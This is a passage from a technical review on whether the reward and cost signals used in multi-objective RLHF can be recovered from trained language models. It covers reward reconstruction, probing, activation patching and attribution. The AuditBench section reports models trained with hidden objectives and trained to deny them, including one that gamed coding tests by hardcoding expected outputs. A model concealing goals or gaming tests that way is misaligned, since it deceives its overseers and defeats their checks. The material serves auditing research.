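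Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the uncertainty by concentrating on difficult pairs. They add a second linear score that learns only from pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, or from texts that it misclassifies according to toxicity labels. To measure how close a reconstruction is to the true reward, they remove differences of shift and scale and add up the remaining disagreements, which gives 0 for a perfect match and at most 2. On Pythia-410M, the versions with a logistic loss gave these results:

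| Method | F1 score for toxicity | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs treated alike | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Emphasis on texts misclassified according to labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Emphasis on wrong or nearly tied pairs | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that classified toxicity best was the furthest from the true reward, although the paper describes it as the closest. The version that was actually closest needs labels for the quality that the reward measures, so the investigator must already know what to look for.

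Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring a larger margin on difficult pairs shrinks the set of possible rewards. This is less useful than it sounds, because any reward that already ranks all the pairs correctly can satisfy any margin if its scores are multiplied by a large enough number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The theorem mainly rules out rewards with small scales. It doesn't guarantee that the remaining rewards are closer to the truth, and the results in the table show that they can be further away.

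### One coefficient for two objectives

All these methods look for one total reward. Even a perfect reconstruction of the total would leave the parts undetermined. Suppose the reward and cost models both depend on the same features of a text, with $R = \sum_i a_i f_i$ and $C = \sum_i c_i f_i$, and that the reconstruction finds exactly these features. Its coefficients are then

$$\omega_i = \frac{a_i - \lambda c_i}{\beta}.$$

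For $n$ features, the investigator has $n$ coefficients but $2n$ unknowns, even if λ and β are known. In the door example, suppose one feature represents "gives instructions for breaking in" and adds 3 to helpfulness and 5 to cost. With λ = 0.88 and β = 1, its coefficient is 3 − 4.4 = −1.4. The coefficient would be the same if training had used no cost model and the helpfulness reward had penalised such instructions by 1.4, so the ambiguity from the previous section also arises within a single feature.

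The division would be easier if each feature mattered to only one objective, but the fitting process does not ensure this. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce the new network's internal state with few features active at a time, without any information about which objectives the developers used.

The number of features or objectives found also doesn't show how many reward signals were used in training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes Obj-Disco, a method that lists several objectives in plain language. In one test, the researchers trained a policy with GRPO on a single helpfulness reward, and the objectives found included "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". That is a valuable warning for an auditor, but someone who took each objective for a separate training signal would wrongly conclude that the developers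 had a reward for permissiveness.

Researchers can match internal features to objectives more easily when they know what the network learned from. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. They found neurons that promote one quality and often suppress the other, and they could check these neurons against models trained on a single known objective. An outsider with a reconstructed reward cannot make this comparison.

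Another option is to choose the features in advance. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the reward to a small set of named features, so its weights are easy to read. But the practitioner chooses and names the features, and if "harm" is one of them, it can receive a large weight even for a policy trained without a cost model.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) is the closest attempt to recover reward and cost separately. Its method infers a task reward and one or more safety costs from demonstrations. Someone must first label the demonstrations as desirable or undesirable, so the separation relies on these labels as well as on behaviour. The method was tested in a text-based navigation game with danger zones.

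*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the result that demonstrations alone can give a cautious estimate of which behaviour satisfies a set of constraints. This estimate doesn't show how strongly a cost signal penalised other behaviour during training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already named inferring constraints for language models, instead of training a cost model on preferences, as a direction for future research.

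As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reconstructed the reward of a language model trained with separate reward and cost signals and checked whether both signals could be recovered. *LocusRL* (October 2026) lists *The Alignment Auditor* and *IR3* among the main work on auditing objectives, and both used policies trained on one score at a time. Bou and colleagues examined toxicity and helpfulness in separate experiments. Like Patel and colleagues, they leave multiple objectives to future work.

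The experiment is feasible because the *Safe RLHF* group has released reward and cost models. A researcher could train one policy with two critics and a fixed λ, and a second with one critic on $R - \lambda C$. They would then reconstruct each policy's reward, use other data to sort the features into a helpfulness group and a harm group, and compare each group's total with the known reward and cost. If the two groups matched reward and cost equally well for both policies, the division would reflect the content of the responses and not the use of separate signals. This result is likely, because with a fixed λ and accurate critics both designs give the policy the same updates.

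## Looking for the objectives inside the trained network

Reconstructing a reward uses only the responses a model writes. An investigator with the weights can also read the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. These could differ between two policies even if they refuse equally often.

A network represents harmfulness if its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Such a representation is not in itself a trace of the training signal that changed a behaviour, because it can come from pretraining, when the model learns to continue ordinary text and no reward or cost model is involved.

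### Probing for harmfulness

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a network's activations. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained one on GPT-2 Medium, a small early language model. They took 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, averaged the last layer's activations over each comment, and fitted a linear classifier to 90% of them. It classified 94% of the rest correctly. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations while the model wrote lowered the average toxicity score of its text from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction also affects what the model writes. GPT-2 had not yet received any preference training, so no reward or cost signal could have produced this representation of toxicity.

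In chat models, researchers have found separate representations of harm and refusal. A chat template adds a few marker tokens after the user's instruction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template. At each position they located one cluster of harmful instructions that the model refused and another of harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell closer to:

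| Instruction | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refuses it | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations at the end of the instruction reflect the content of the request, and those at the end of the template reflect what the model is about to do. A model could represent the question about the neighbour's door as harmful and still answer it.

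Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. After each harmless instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

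This shows that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. A commenter on the researchers' post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a true refusal would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly promote refusal words. If so, it would favour "No" whatever the model's judgement.

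A harmfulness direction in a policy doesn't necessarily correspond to the cost signal, because a policy trained without a cost model, on helpfulness judgements that penalised burglary instructions, would also have to recognise burglary. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same even after fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful instructions, so a representation can persist while the behaviour it might explain reverses.

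Running the same probe on the reference model is a simple check. If the probe works equally well there, the latest round of training did not create the representation. A closer link between harmfulness and refusal after training would be more interesting, but it might not come from a cost critic. *HARC* (2026), for example, extracts a direction for each from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and trains the model to couple them, as a defence against prompts designed to get past refusals.

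### Comparing the network before and after training

Comparing the trained policy with its reference model shows what fine-tuning changed. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and every part of the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, including the vectors that promote toxic words. Small changes spread over the layers made the model activate these vectors less often. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors, and they restored the toxic behaviour by making the vectors easier to activate.

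In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the improvement this explains. They ran the original model with the activations of selected neurons set to their average values in the trained model, a method called *activation patching*. If those neurons accounted for the whole change, patching them would lower toxicity as much as DPO did. The table shows the result for the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe.

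| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | After patching 256 neurons | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

The rest of the change was spread over the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from the toxicity direction and the others moved towards it, with a small net reduction. Patching four larger groups of neurons reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect, but Yang and colleagues drew all four from the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, so a large reduction was likely.

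In these experiments, training on one objective slightly changed nearly every neuron. Two objectives would act on the same neurons, so subtracting the reference model from the trained policy would give only their combined effect.

The aim of training is easier to identify from a network's activations when the training covers one narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI agent that could examine activation differences identified the broad aim for 91% of the models with five queries, while the best agent without them managed 39% with 50 queries. This is probably because all the training texts shared a subject, which let the network lower its loss by shifting its activations the same way on every input. When the researchers removed this shift, the models predicted their training texts less well.

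Broad chat training left little or no readable difference. Helpfulness and harmlessness training also covers many subjects, so a method that works on a model trained only on burglary questions may fail on an ordinary assistant.

### Auditing a model for a planted behaviour

In a hidden-objective audit, researchers train a behaviour into a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models. Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the investigator.

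The benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained models to show each behaviour, using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or with KTO, a method that also penalises examples of confession. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run.

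| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and imitation, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

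Training methods also affected how easy a behaviour was to find. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with models trained on documents and imitation, but on 22.2% with models trained on conversations and KTO, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The difference may come from the training text, since the documents describe the behaviour and the conversations only demonstrate it. With separate reward and cost signals, the policy can write the same responses and receive the same combined score through either signal, so the text contains no such difference.

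Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator agent often failed to reach the right answer even when it had good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Asking an investigator to choose between two named signals would avoid this difficulty, because the correct hypothesis would be one of the two options.

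### Value heads attached to the policy

Value heads on the policy's own network are the most promising route for a trace, because their training losses can change layers that the policy also uses. Suppose $h$ is the network's internal state at some point in a response, and two linear heads predict the reward and cost still to come as $V^r = w_r^\top h$ and $V^c = w_c^\top h$. If the true values turn out to be $G^r$ and $G^c$, reducing half the squared error of each head pushes $h$ in the direction

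$$(G^r - V^r)\,w_r + (G^c - V^c)\,w_c.$$

A single head on the combined score would push the state $h$ along only one direction, $w$. With two heads, an unexpected fall in reward pushes $h$ along $-w_r$, and an unexpected rise in cost pushes it along $+w_c$. These pushes can differ even when both events affect the combined advantage equally. Training moves $h$ by adjusting the shared weights that produce it.

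One possible trace is a change in what a penalised behaviour resembles inside the network. The cost head learns mostly from harmful responses, so a behaviour penalised through the cost might become more similar to harmful content, while one penalised through the reward might become more similar to unhelpful content.

The heads could also learn without such a change. If the pretrained network already has a feature for the penalised behaviour, the reward head can give it a negative weight, or the cost head a positive one. The information about the signal would then be in the heads, which the policy doesn't need to generate text. An investigator who had the policy but no saved copy of the heads couldn't recover it. Even if a trace did form, it might fade once the policy stops producing the penalised behaviour and the heads stop making errors about it.

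Two systems from 2026 have one value head per objective. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which adds two-layer value heads to the language model being trained, so the policy and the heads share a network. MOC fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. The paper's algorithm and list of settings don't specify whether the heads' losses reach the shared trainable weights or stop at the heads. Training the heads could leave a trace of the objectives in the shared network only if the losses reach those weights.

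MOC also puts the weight of each objective in the prompt, so users can choose the balance between them. This gives the policy another way to learn how the objectives differ. If an investigator found a trace of the objectives in an MOC model, it could come from the prompts instead of the value heads.

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a critic with one head per objective and calculate a separate advantage for each. Their algorithm gives the critic its own parameters and update, and their settings list it as a multi-head MLP, a small network of fully connected layers. This suggests that the critic's trainable weights are separate from the policy's, although it could still take the policy's internal state as input. If the critic's losses don't update the policy's weights, they give the separate objectives no more of a way to leave a trace in the policy than the separate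 critics in *Safe RLHF* do.

Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, also changes the balance between objectives at every token. When one objective has a negative advantage and the others are positive on balance, it multiplies the negative advantage by

$$m = \frac{2}{1 + e^{S/\tau}},$$

where $S$ is the weighted advantage of the other objectives, divided by the length of their weight vector, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the factor falls. With two objectives, $S$ is just the other objective's advantage. If a token has an advantage of +1.2 for helpfulness and −0.9 for harmlessness, and $\tau$ is 0.5, $m$ is 0.17 and the harmlessness advantage counts as only −0.15. Moving a penalty from one objective to the other would therefore change the update as well as the signal that carried it. Tan and colleagues designed this leniency to escape poor compromises, but it makes their system unsuitable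 for testing whether the signal itself leaves a trace.

### A test with an arbitrary phrase

A clean test needs a behaviour unrelated to helpfulness or harm. Otherwise an investigator could guess the signal from the content. A harmless phrase such as "as it happens" would work. The reference model should use it fairly often, say in 20% of responses, because training can penalise only what the policy writes. Supervised training on examples can raise the rate if necessary.

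The same penalty on a behaviour can enter through the reward or the cost without changing the combined score, which is the ambiguity that motivates the test. With λ fixed at 1, a short piece of code subtracts 2 from the reward of any response containing the phrase in one run and adds 2 to its cost in the other:

| | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty through the reward | $R - 2$ | $C$ | $R - C - 2$ |
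| Penalty through the cost | $R$ | $C + 2$ | $R - C - 2$ |

The code applies the penalty after the reward and cost models have scored the response, so neither model has to learn about the phrase. Setting λ to 1 makes the penalty the same size in both signals. With λ = 2, the cost would rise by only 1 and the cost head would make smaller errors than the reward head, so the size of the errors alone could reveal which signal carried the penalty. Under the simple formula for the optimum with β = 1, both runs should reduce the phrase from 20% of responses to about 3%, if the rest of the score doesn't depend on the phrase.

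Researchers would train such pairs with several arrangements of critics. Both runs in a pair start from the same random seed and use the same phrase, and each new pair gets a new seed and a new phrase. The advantages have to be combined before clipping, without separate normalisation, so that the signals differ only in the ways listed here:

| Arrangement | What can differ between the two runs |
|---|---|
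| One critic on the combined score | Only rounding in the arithmetic |
| Two separate critics | The critics' errors |
| Two value heads on the policy's network, with their losses blocked from the shared layers | The heads' errors |
| Two value heads on the policy's network, with their losses reaching the shared layers | The heads' errors and their effect on the shared layers |

A blind investigator then receives the two policies of a pair in random order, along with the phrase, the reference model, and the reward and cost models, but no critics, value heads or logs. The investigator must identify which policy was penalized through the cost. Guessing would be right half the time.

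The investigator could use any of the methods described above and practise on labelled pairs from other seeds. For example, the investigator could average the difference between the two policies' activations on text containing the phrase, and check whether it points towards harmful or unhelpful content. The policies might also behave differently, for example if the one penalised through the cost is slower to help users who write "as it happens" themselves. The researchers should check that both policies use the phrase about equally often, since a difference in frequency could reveal which policy is which.

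With 20 pairs, an investigator would need 15 correct answers, which someone guessing would get about 2% of the time. An investigator who could identify the signal in 75% of pairs would get 15 only about 62% of the time. With 40 pairs and a threshold of 26, that investigator would succeed about 95% of the time, and someone guessing would succeed 4% of the time. Forty pairs for each of the four arrangements would take 320 training runs, so small models are the practical choice.

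If investigators succeeded with a single critic, that would point to a flaw in the experiment, such as a revealing file name, because the two runs are mathematically identical. If they succeeded only when the heads' losses reach the shared layers, that would show that those losses leave a trace. If they also succeeded with two separate critics, critic errors alone would be enough to leave one. If they failed in every case, a trace might still exist, but the result would show a limit on what these methods can find in models of that size, even when the investigator knows where to look and has a matching model for comparison.

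An adaptive λ would spoil the test because it would rise in only one of the two runs. While 20% of responses contain the phrase, applying the penalty through the cost raises the average cost by 0.4, and applying it through the reward leaves the average cost unchanged. Suppose the average cost would otherwise be exactly at its limit. With the logarithmic rule from *Safe RLHF* and a learning rate of 0.04, ten updates at this excess would raise λ from 1 to about 1.19 in the cost run. That run would then penalise the phrase more heavily and also put more weight on every other kind of harm. An investigator could identify it by its higher refusal rate without finding any stored information about the phrase. Raising the cost limit by 0.4 would correct for this only at the start, because the penalty adds less to the average cost as the phrase becomes rarer.

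None of the probing, model-comparison or auditing studies discussed here runs this test. *AuditBench* comes closest because it trains the same behaviour into a model in different ways, but it also changes the training text, and the investigator's task is to find the behaviour, not the signal that produced it.

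## Training so that a record of the reasons survives

The easiest way to preserve the reasons for an update is to save the separate reward and cost advantages during training. They are ordinary numbers in memory until the program discards them with the rest of the batch. A developer who saves them doesn't have to search the finished weights for a trace of those reasons.

### Logging the separate signals

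For each action, a PPO program already holds the state, the action, the reward, the log-probability, the critic's prediction and the advantage (Hu, Wu and colleagues, *A Snapshot of Influence*, 2025). With two critics, it holds two predictions and two advantages. For one million responses of 300 tokens, storing two advantages per token takes 1.2 GB at two bytes each, and storing the tokens themselves takes another 1.2 GB at four bytes each. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so two numbers per response are enough, or 4 MB in total. λ adds one number per step. Checkpoints are much larger. A policy with seven billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so twenty checkpoints take 280 GB.

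Logging the text of responses is as important as logging the numbers. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tried to trace a planted behaviour back through a GRPO run whose logs stored only hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into the responses. Nautiyal therefore had to generate new responses from a checkpoint to analyse them individually. The checks also caught a run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the files of both, so every log entry should identify its run.

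With such a log, a developer can look up the moment when the policy answered the question about the neighbour's door with "Sorry". The entry gives the estimated reward advantage of −1.5 and the estimated cost advantage of −2.5. These estimates can be wrong. Hu and colleagues found that, in a simple grid game, the records that most harmed learning often had an advantage with the wrong sign. A wrong advantage still belongs in the log because it changed the policy.

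The log covers only responses from training. Suppose the finished model refuses to tell a locksmith how to open a jammed lock, and no training prompt mentioned locksmiths. The log has no entry for this request, and the refusal must come from updates on other prompts.

### Splitting each update by objective

*Training-data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Hu and colleagues apply it to PPO by comparing the gradient of a training record's objective with the gradient of the behaviour's log-probability. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the record made the behaviour more likely.

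Their method uses one advantage per record, but it extends easily to two. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of training token $t$, and $g_b$ the gradient for a behaviour $b$ on a new prompt $x'$. For a small step of size $\eta$ with the combined advantage from *Safe RLHF*,

$$\Delta \log \pi(b \mid x') \approx \underbrace{\frac{\eta}{1+\lambda}\sum_t \hat A^r_t\, (g_t \cdot g_b)}_{\text{reward part}} \; \underbrace{-\; \frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\lambda}\sum_t \hat A^c_t\, (g_t \cdot g_b)}_{\text{cost part}}.$$

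Suppose λ is 1, $t$ is "Sorry" in reply to the would-be burglar, $b$ is "Sorry" in reply to the locksmith, and $\eta\,(g_t \cdot g_b)$ is 0.01. The reward part is 0.01 × (−1.5)/2 = −0.0075, and the cost part is 0.01 × 2.5/2 = +0.0125. Training on this one token raises the log-probability of refusing the locksmith by 0.005, entirely because of the harm signal.

The formula describes the first update on a batch. In later updates on the same batch, PPO's probability ratio multiplies each term, and clipped tokens drop out. The KL penalty and any supervised loss need their own terms, so a developer should add the KL penalty to the loss separately instead of mixing it into both advantages as *Safe RLHF* does.

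At each step, the program can run one backward pass for the reward part and one for the cost part, without computing a gradient for every token. It then multiplies each result by $g_b$ for each behaviour on a list chosen in advance. Summing these products over training gives running reward and cost totals for each behaviour. Between two checkpoints, the two parts should add up to the measured change in the behaviour's log-probability. A large discrepancy means the approximation has failed.

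A developer who wants to study other behaviours later can store a compressed copy of both parts. Nautiyal compresses a gradient to 65,536 numbers by multiplying each entry by a random sign and adding it to one of 65,536 sums. This approximately preserves dot products between gradients. Storing two copies per step takes about 0.5 MB, or 0.5 GB for 1,000 steps. The developer also needs the checkpoints, because $g_b$ changes as the policy changes.

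### Adaptive optimisers and long training

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose the reward part of one weight's gradient is steadily +3 and the cost part is −4. The total is −1 and its typical size is 1, so Adam moves the weight by −1 unit. The account would list +3 from reward and −4 from cost. These parts add up to the real step, but neither objective would have produced its part by itself. With the reward alone, Adam would have divided 3 by 3 and moved the weight by +1, and with the cost alone, it would have divided −4 by 4 and moved the weight by −1.

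Hu and colleagues use ordinary gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports that the squared gradients in Adam's denominator also produce a second-order error that first-order estimates miss. A developer can at least make the reward and cost parts add up to the actual step by keeping a separate running average of the reward gradient, dividing it by Adam's own denominator, and treating the rest of the step as the cost part. For seven billion weights, the extra average takes 28 GB of memory.

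Time causes a different problem. A response from early in training affects the final policy through every later update, and the changed policy also writes different responses to learn from. Hu and colleagues avoid this by studying one round of training at a time, and they acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, instead estimate how the final policy would differ if a given sample had been left out of one update. They start with the change in the weights from omitting the sample and carry it forward through each later step:

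$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = \left(I - \tfrac{\eta}{n} H\right)\Delta + \text{effect of the changed responses}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over the $n$ samples in the batch. It describes how a shift in the weights changes the next gradient. The calculation is linear in Δ, so one could do it separately for the reward and cost parts of a sample.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates on two simulated robots by removing sets of samples and retraining over two rounds. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simple product of gradients. Including the effect of changed responses made almost no difference. The estimates were better than the simple product, but a correlation of about 0.2 after two rounds is a weak basis for explaining a refusal after hundreds of rounds.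 In a lunar-landing game, some samples that looked harmful in the short term were beneficial in the long term.

In *Safe RLHF*, a harmful response also raises λ, so omitting the response would change the balance between the objectives for the rest of the run. This method leaves out that effect too. Retraining without one reward, as Wu and colleagues did, includes all these effects.

### Can attribution find the cause of a behaviour?

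The practical successes come mostly from filtering data. When Hu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model against toxicity, removing records with negative scores cut the total running time to about a quarter. On a similar task, Liu and colleagues' filter was more than twice as fast as that method. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to remove faulty reasoning from PPO training. These results show that the scores are informative on average, which is enough for a filter to help despite many mistakes but not enough to reliably explain a single behaviour.

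Nautiyal's experiment is a stricter test because the cause is known. Ten supervised examples first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to connect the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, half of the responses could receive a bonus for containing "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the boosted responses reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. Attribution should therefore have identified the boosted responses.

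The table compares scores that use the direction of the gradient with scores that use only its size and no information about the behaviour. The last two rows give the chance that a response with the planted word outranks one without it, after correcting for the probability the model assigned to each response.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted responses among those ranked highest, by direction | 40% | 38% | 42% |
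| Same, by size alone | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Same, by chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Single responses ranked correctly, by direction | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| Single responses ranked correctly, by size alone | 73% | 52% | 74% |

The scores in the first row look good only because they separate steps with large updates from steps with hardly any. GRPO updates the policy only when rewards differ within a group, and the bonus created such differences. The results for single responses varied between runs. When Nautiyal drew new responses from the same checkpoint in the second run, the 62% fell to 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

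Looking at individual tokens worked better. Across the three runs, the gradient of "QZXBT" had cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target built from the word's real occurrences, and −0.11 to 0.00 with a target that put the word at the start of an artificial reply. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned on invented facts. The evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole document obscured it. Both results favour recording advantages for each token and measuring their effect on a specific phrase in real responses.

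None of these studies splits the effect by objective. This split may be easier than finding the responsible responses, because it compares two sums per step instead of ranking thousands of responses, but the size of the gradient could be misleading here too. If cost advantages are generally larger than reward advantages, the cost part may look important for every behaviour. A developer can check for this by comparing the refusal with unrelated behaviours, such as the choice between two greetings, and repeating the analysis over several runs. The paired runs proposed in the previous section, which penalise a phrase through a known signal, would show whether the analysis identifies the right signal.

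### A separate policy for each reward

A developer can also build the separation into the model. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, present PRISM, which learns one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy for all kinds of failure. It starts from the objective

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\,\psi\Big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1.$$

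Here $\mu$ is the starting policy, $\alpha_k$ is the weight on reward $k$, and η now sets how strongly rewards count against the KL penalty. The function ψ is large whenever any one of the rewards is low, and γ is its weight. As with the earlier optimum under a KL penalty, the solution is proportional to $\mu\, e^{\eta(\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\psi)}$. Because the weights satisfy $\sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$, $\mu$ can be written as $\prod_k \mu^{\alpha_k} / \mu^{\gamma}$, and each factor can be paired with its own reward:

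$$\pi^* \propto \frac{\prod_k (\pi_k^+)^{\alpha_k}}{(\pi^-)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \pi_k^+ \propto \mu\, e^{\eta R_k}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \mu\, e^{\eta \psi}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. At each token, PRISM adds the *logits*, the scores that a network gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-$$

The derivation is exact for complete responses but approximate when applied token by token, because the probabilities need rescaling at every token by an amount that depends on the text so far.

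All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix after the prompt selects which policy it acts as. For the question about the door, suppose the starting policy gives "First" and "Sorry" equal probability, η is 1, helpfulness and safety each have a weight of 0.5, and γ is 0. The helpfulness branch favours "First" by 3 and the safety branch favours "Sorry" by 5. After weighting, they contribute −1.5 and +2.5 to the log-odds of a refusal, giving it a probability of 73%. A developer can read off these contributions for any new prompt, including the locksmith's, but can't get them from a training log.

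The negative branch pools failures on all the rewards, so it gives no such breakdown. Liang and colleagues chose this design because they argue that undesirable behaviour doesn't need to be traced to individual rewards. They convert each reward's advantage to a number between 0 and 1 and take the geometric mean. A useful but harmful answer might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a safe but useless one the reverse. Both have a geometric mean of 0.3, so the negative branch learns to produce them equally. When it later counts against a response, its logits don't show which kind of failure was responsible. Some of that information survives in the positive branches, which also learn to avoid responses that score badly on their own reward.

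A second limitation is that each positive branch updates the shared network as well as its own prefix, while the negative branch updates only its prefix. Training on helpfulness therefore also changes how the network responds to the safety prefix. The safety branch's contribution shows what the network now produces with that prefix, which may differ from what the network learned from the safety reward.

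The results are mixed compared with methods that combine the rewards. The science figures average correct formatting, correct answers, and answers that are both correct and correctly formatted, over two benchmarks.

| Test | GRPO on the total | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4% | 45.0% | 62.7% |
| Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
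| Tool calls, strict accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | 27.8% | 36.4% | 36.2% |
| Tool calls, ignoring format errors, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.3% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| Helpfulness score, Qwen2.5-3B | 3.03 | 2.95 | 3.17 |
| Harmlessness score, Qwen2.5-3B | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.65 |

Liang and colleagues report 71.3% for PRISM in the second row, but their average for one of the two benchmarks doesn't match its three components. Correcting it lowers PRISM's score to 65.9% and its lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to 2.6. The large gain in the first row comes mainly from formatting. On the harder benchmark, PRISM followed the required format in 81% of answers, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, but was correct in 33%, compared with 31%.

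Running the branches in parallel adds about 5% delay with three rewards, though computation grows with the number of branches. Removing the negative policy lowered strict tool-call accuracy from 36.2% to 34.8%. A developer who cares about explanations may accept that drop so that every contribution can be attributed to a single reward.

To save computation, a developer might *distil* PRISM, which means training an ordinary model to imitate its outputs. The new model would learn from the combined probabilities, which many different sets of branches could produce, so the explanation would survive only if the developer kept the original branches.

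### One output head per objective

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) separate the objectives at the last layer. Their model has one shared network and several output heads, each producing its own logits. They train with DPO and send each pair of responses to the head for its objective. The honesty head therefore learns only from honesty pairs, but the gradients from all the heads add up in the shared network. When generating text, users can choose one head or average the logits of several.

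They trained Llama-3.1-8B on three qualities, with these results:

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| PPO on the summed reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| DPO with weighted objectives in one head | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| Helpfulness head alone | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.224 |
| Honesty head alone | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.230 |
| Truthfulness head alone | 0.626 | 0.346 | 0.229 |
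| Average of the three heads | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

PPO on the summed reward made the model more helpful but less honest and less truthful than before. The averaged heads improved all three. This comparison also changes the training algorithm, so it can't show that the separate heads made the difference. The one-head DPO model is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is much smaller.

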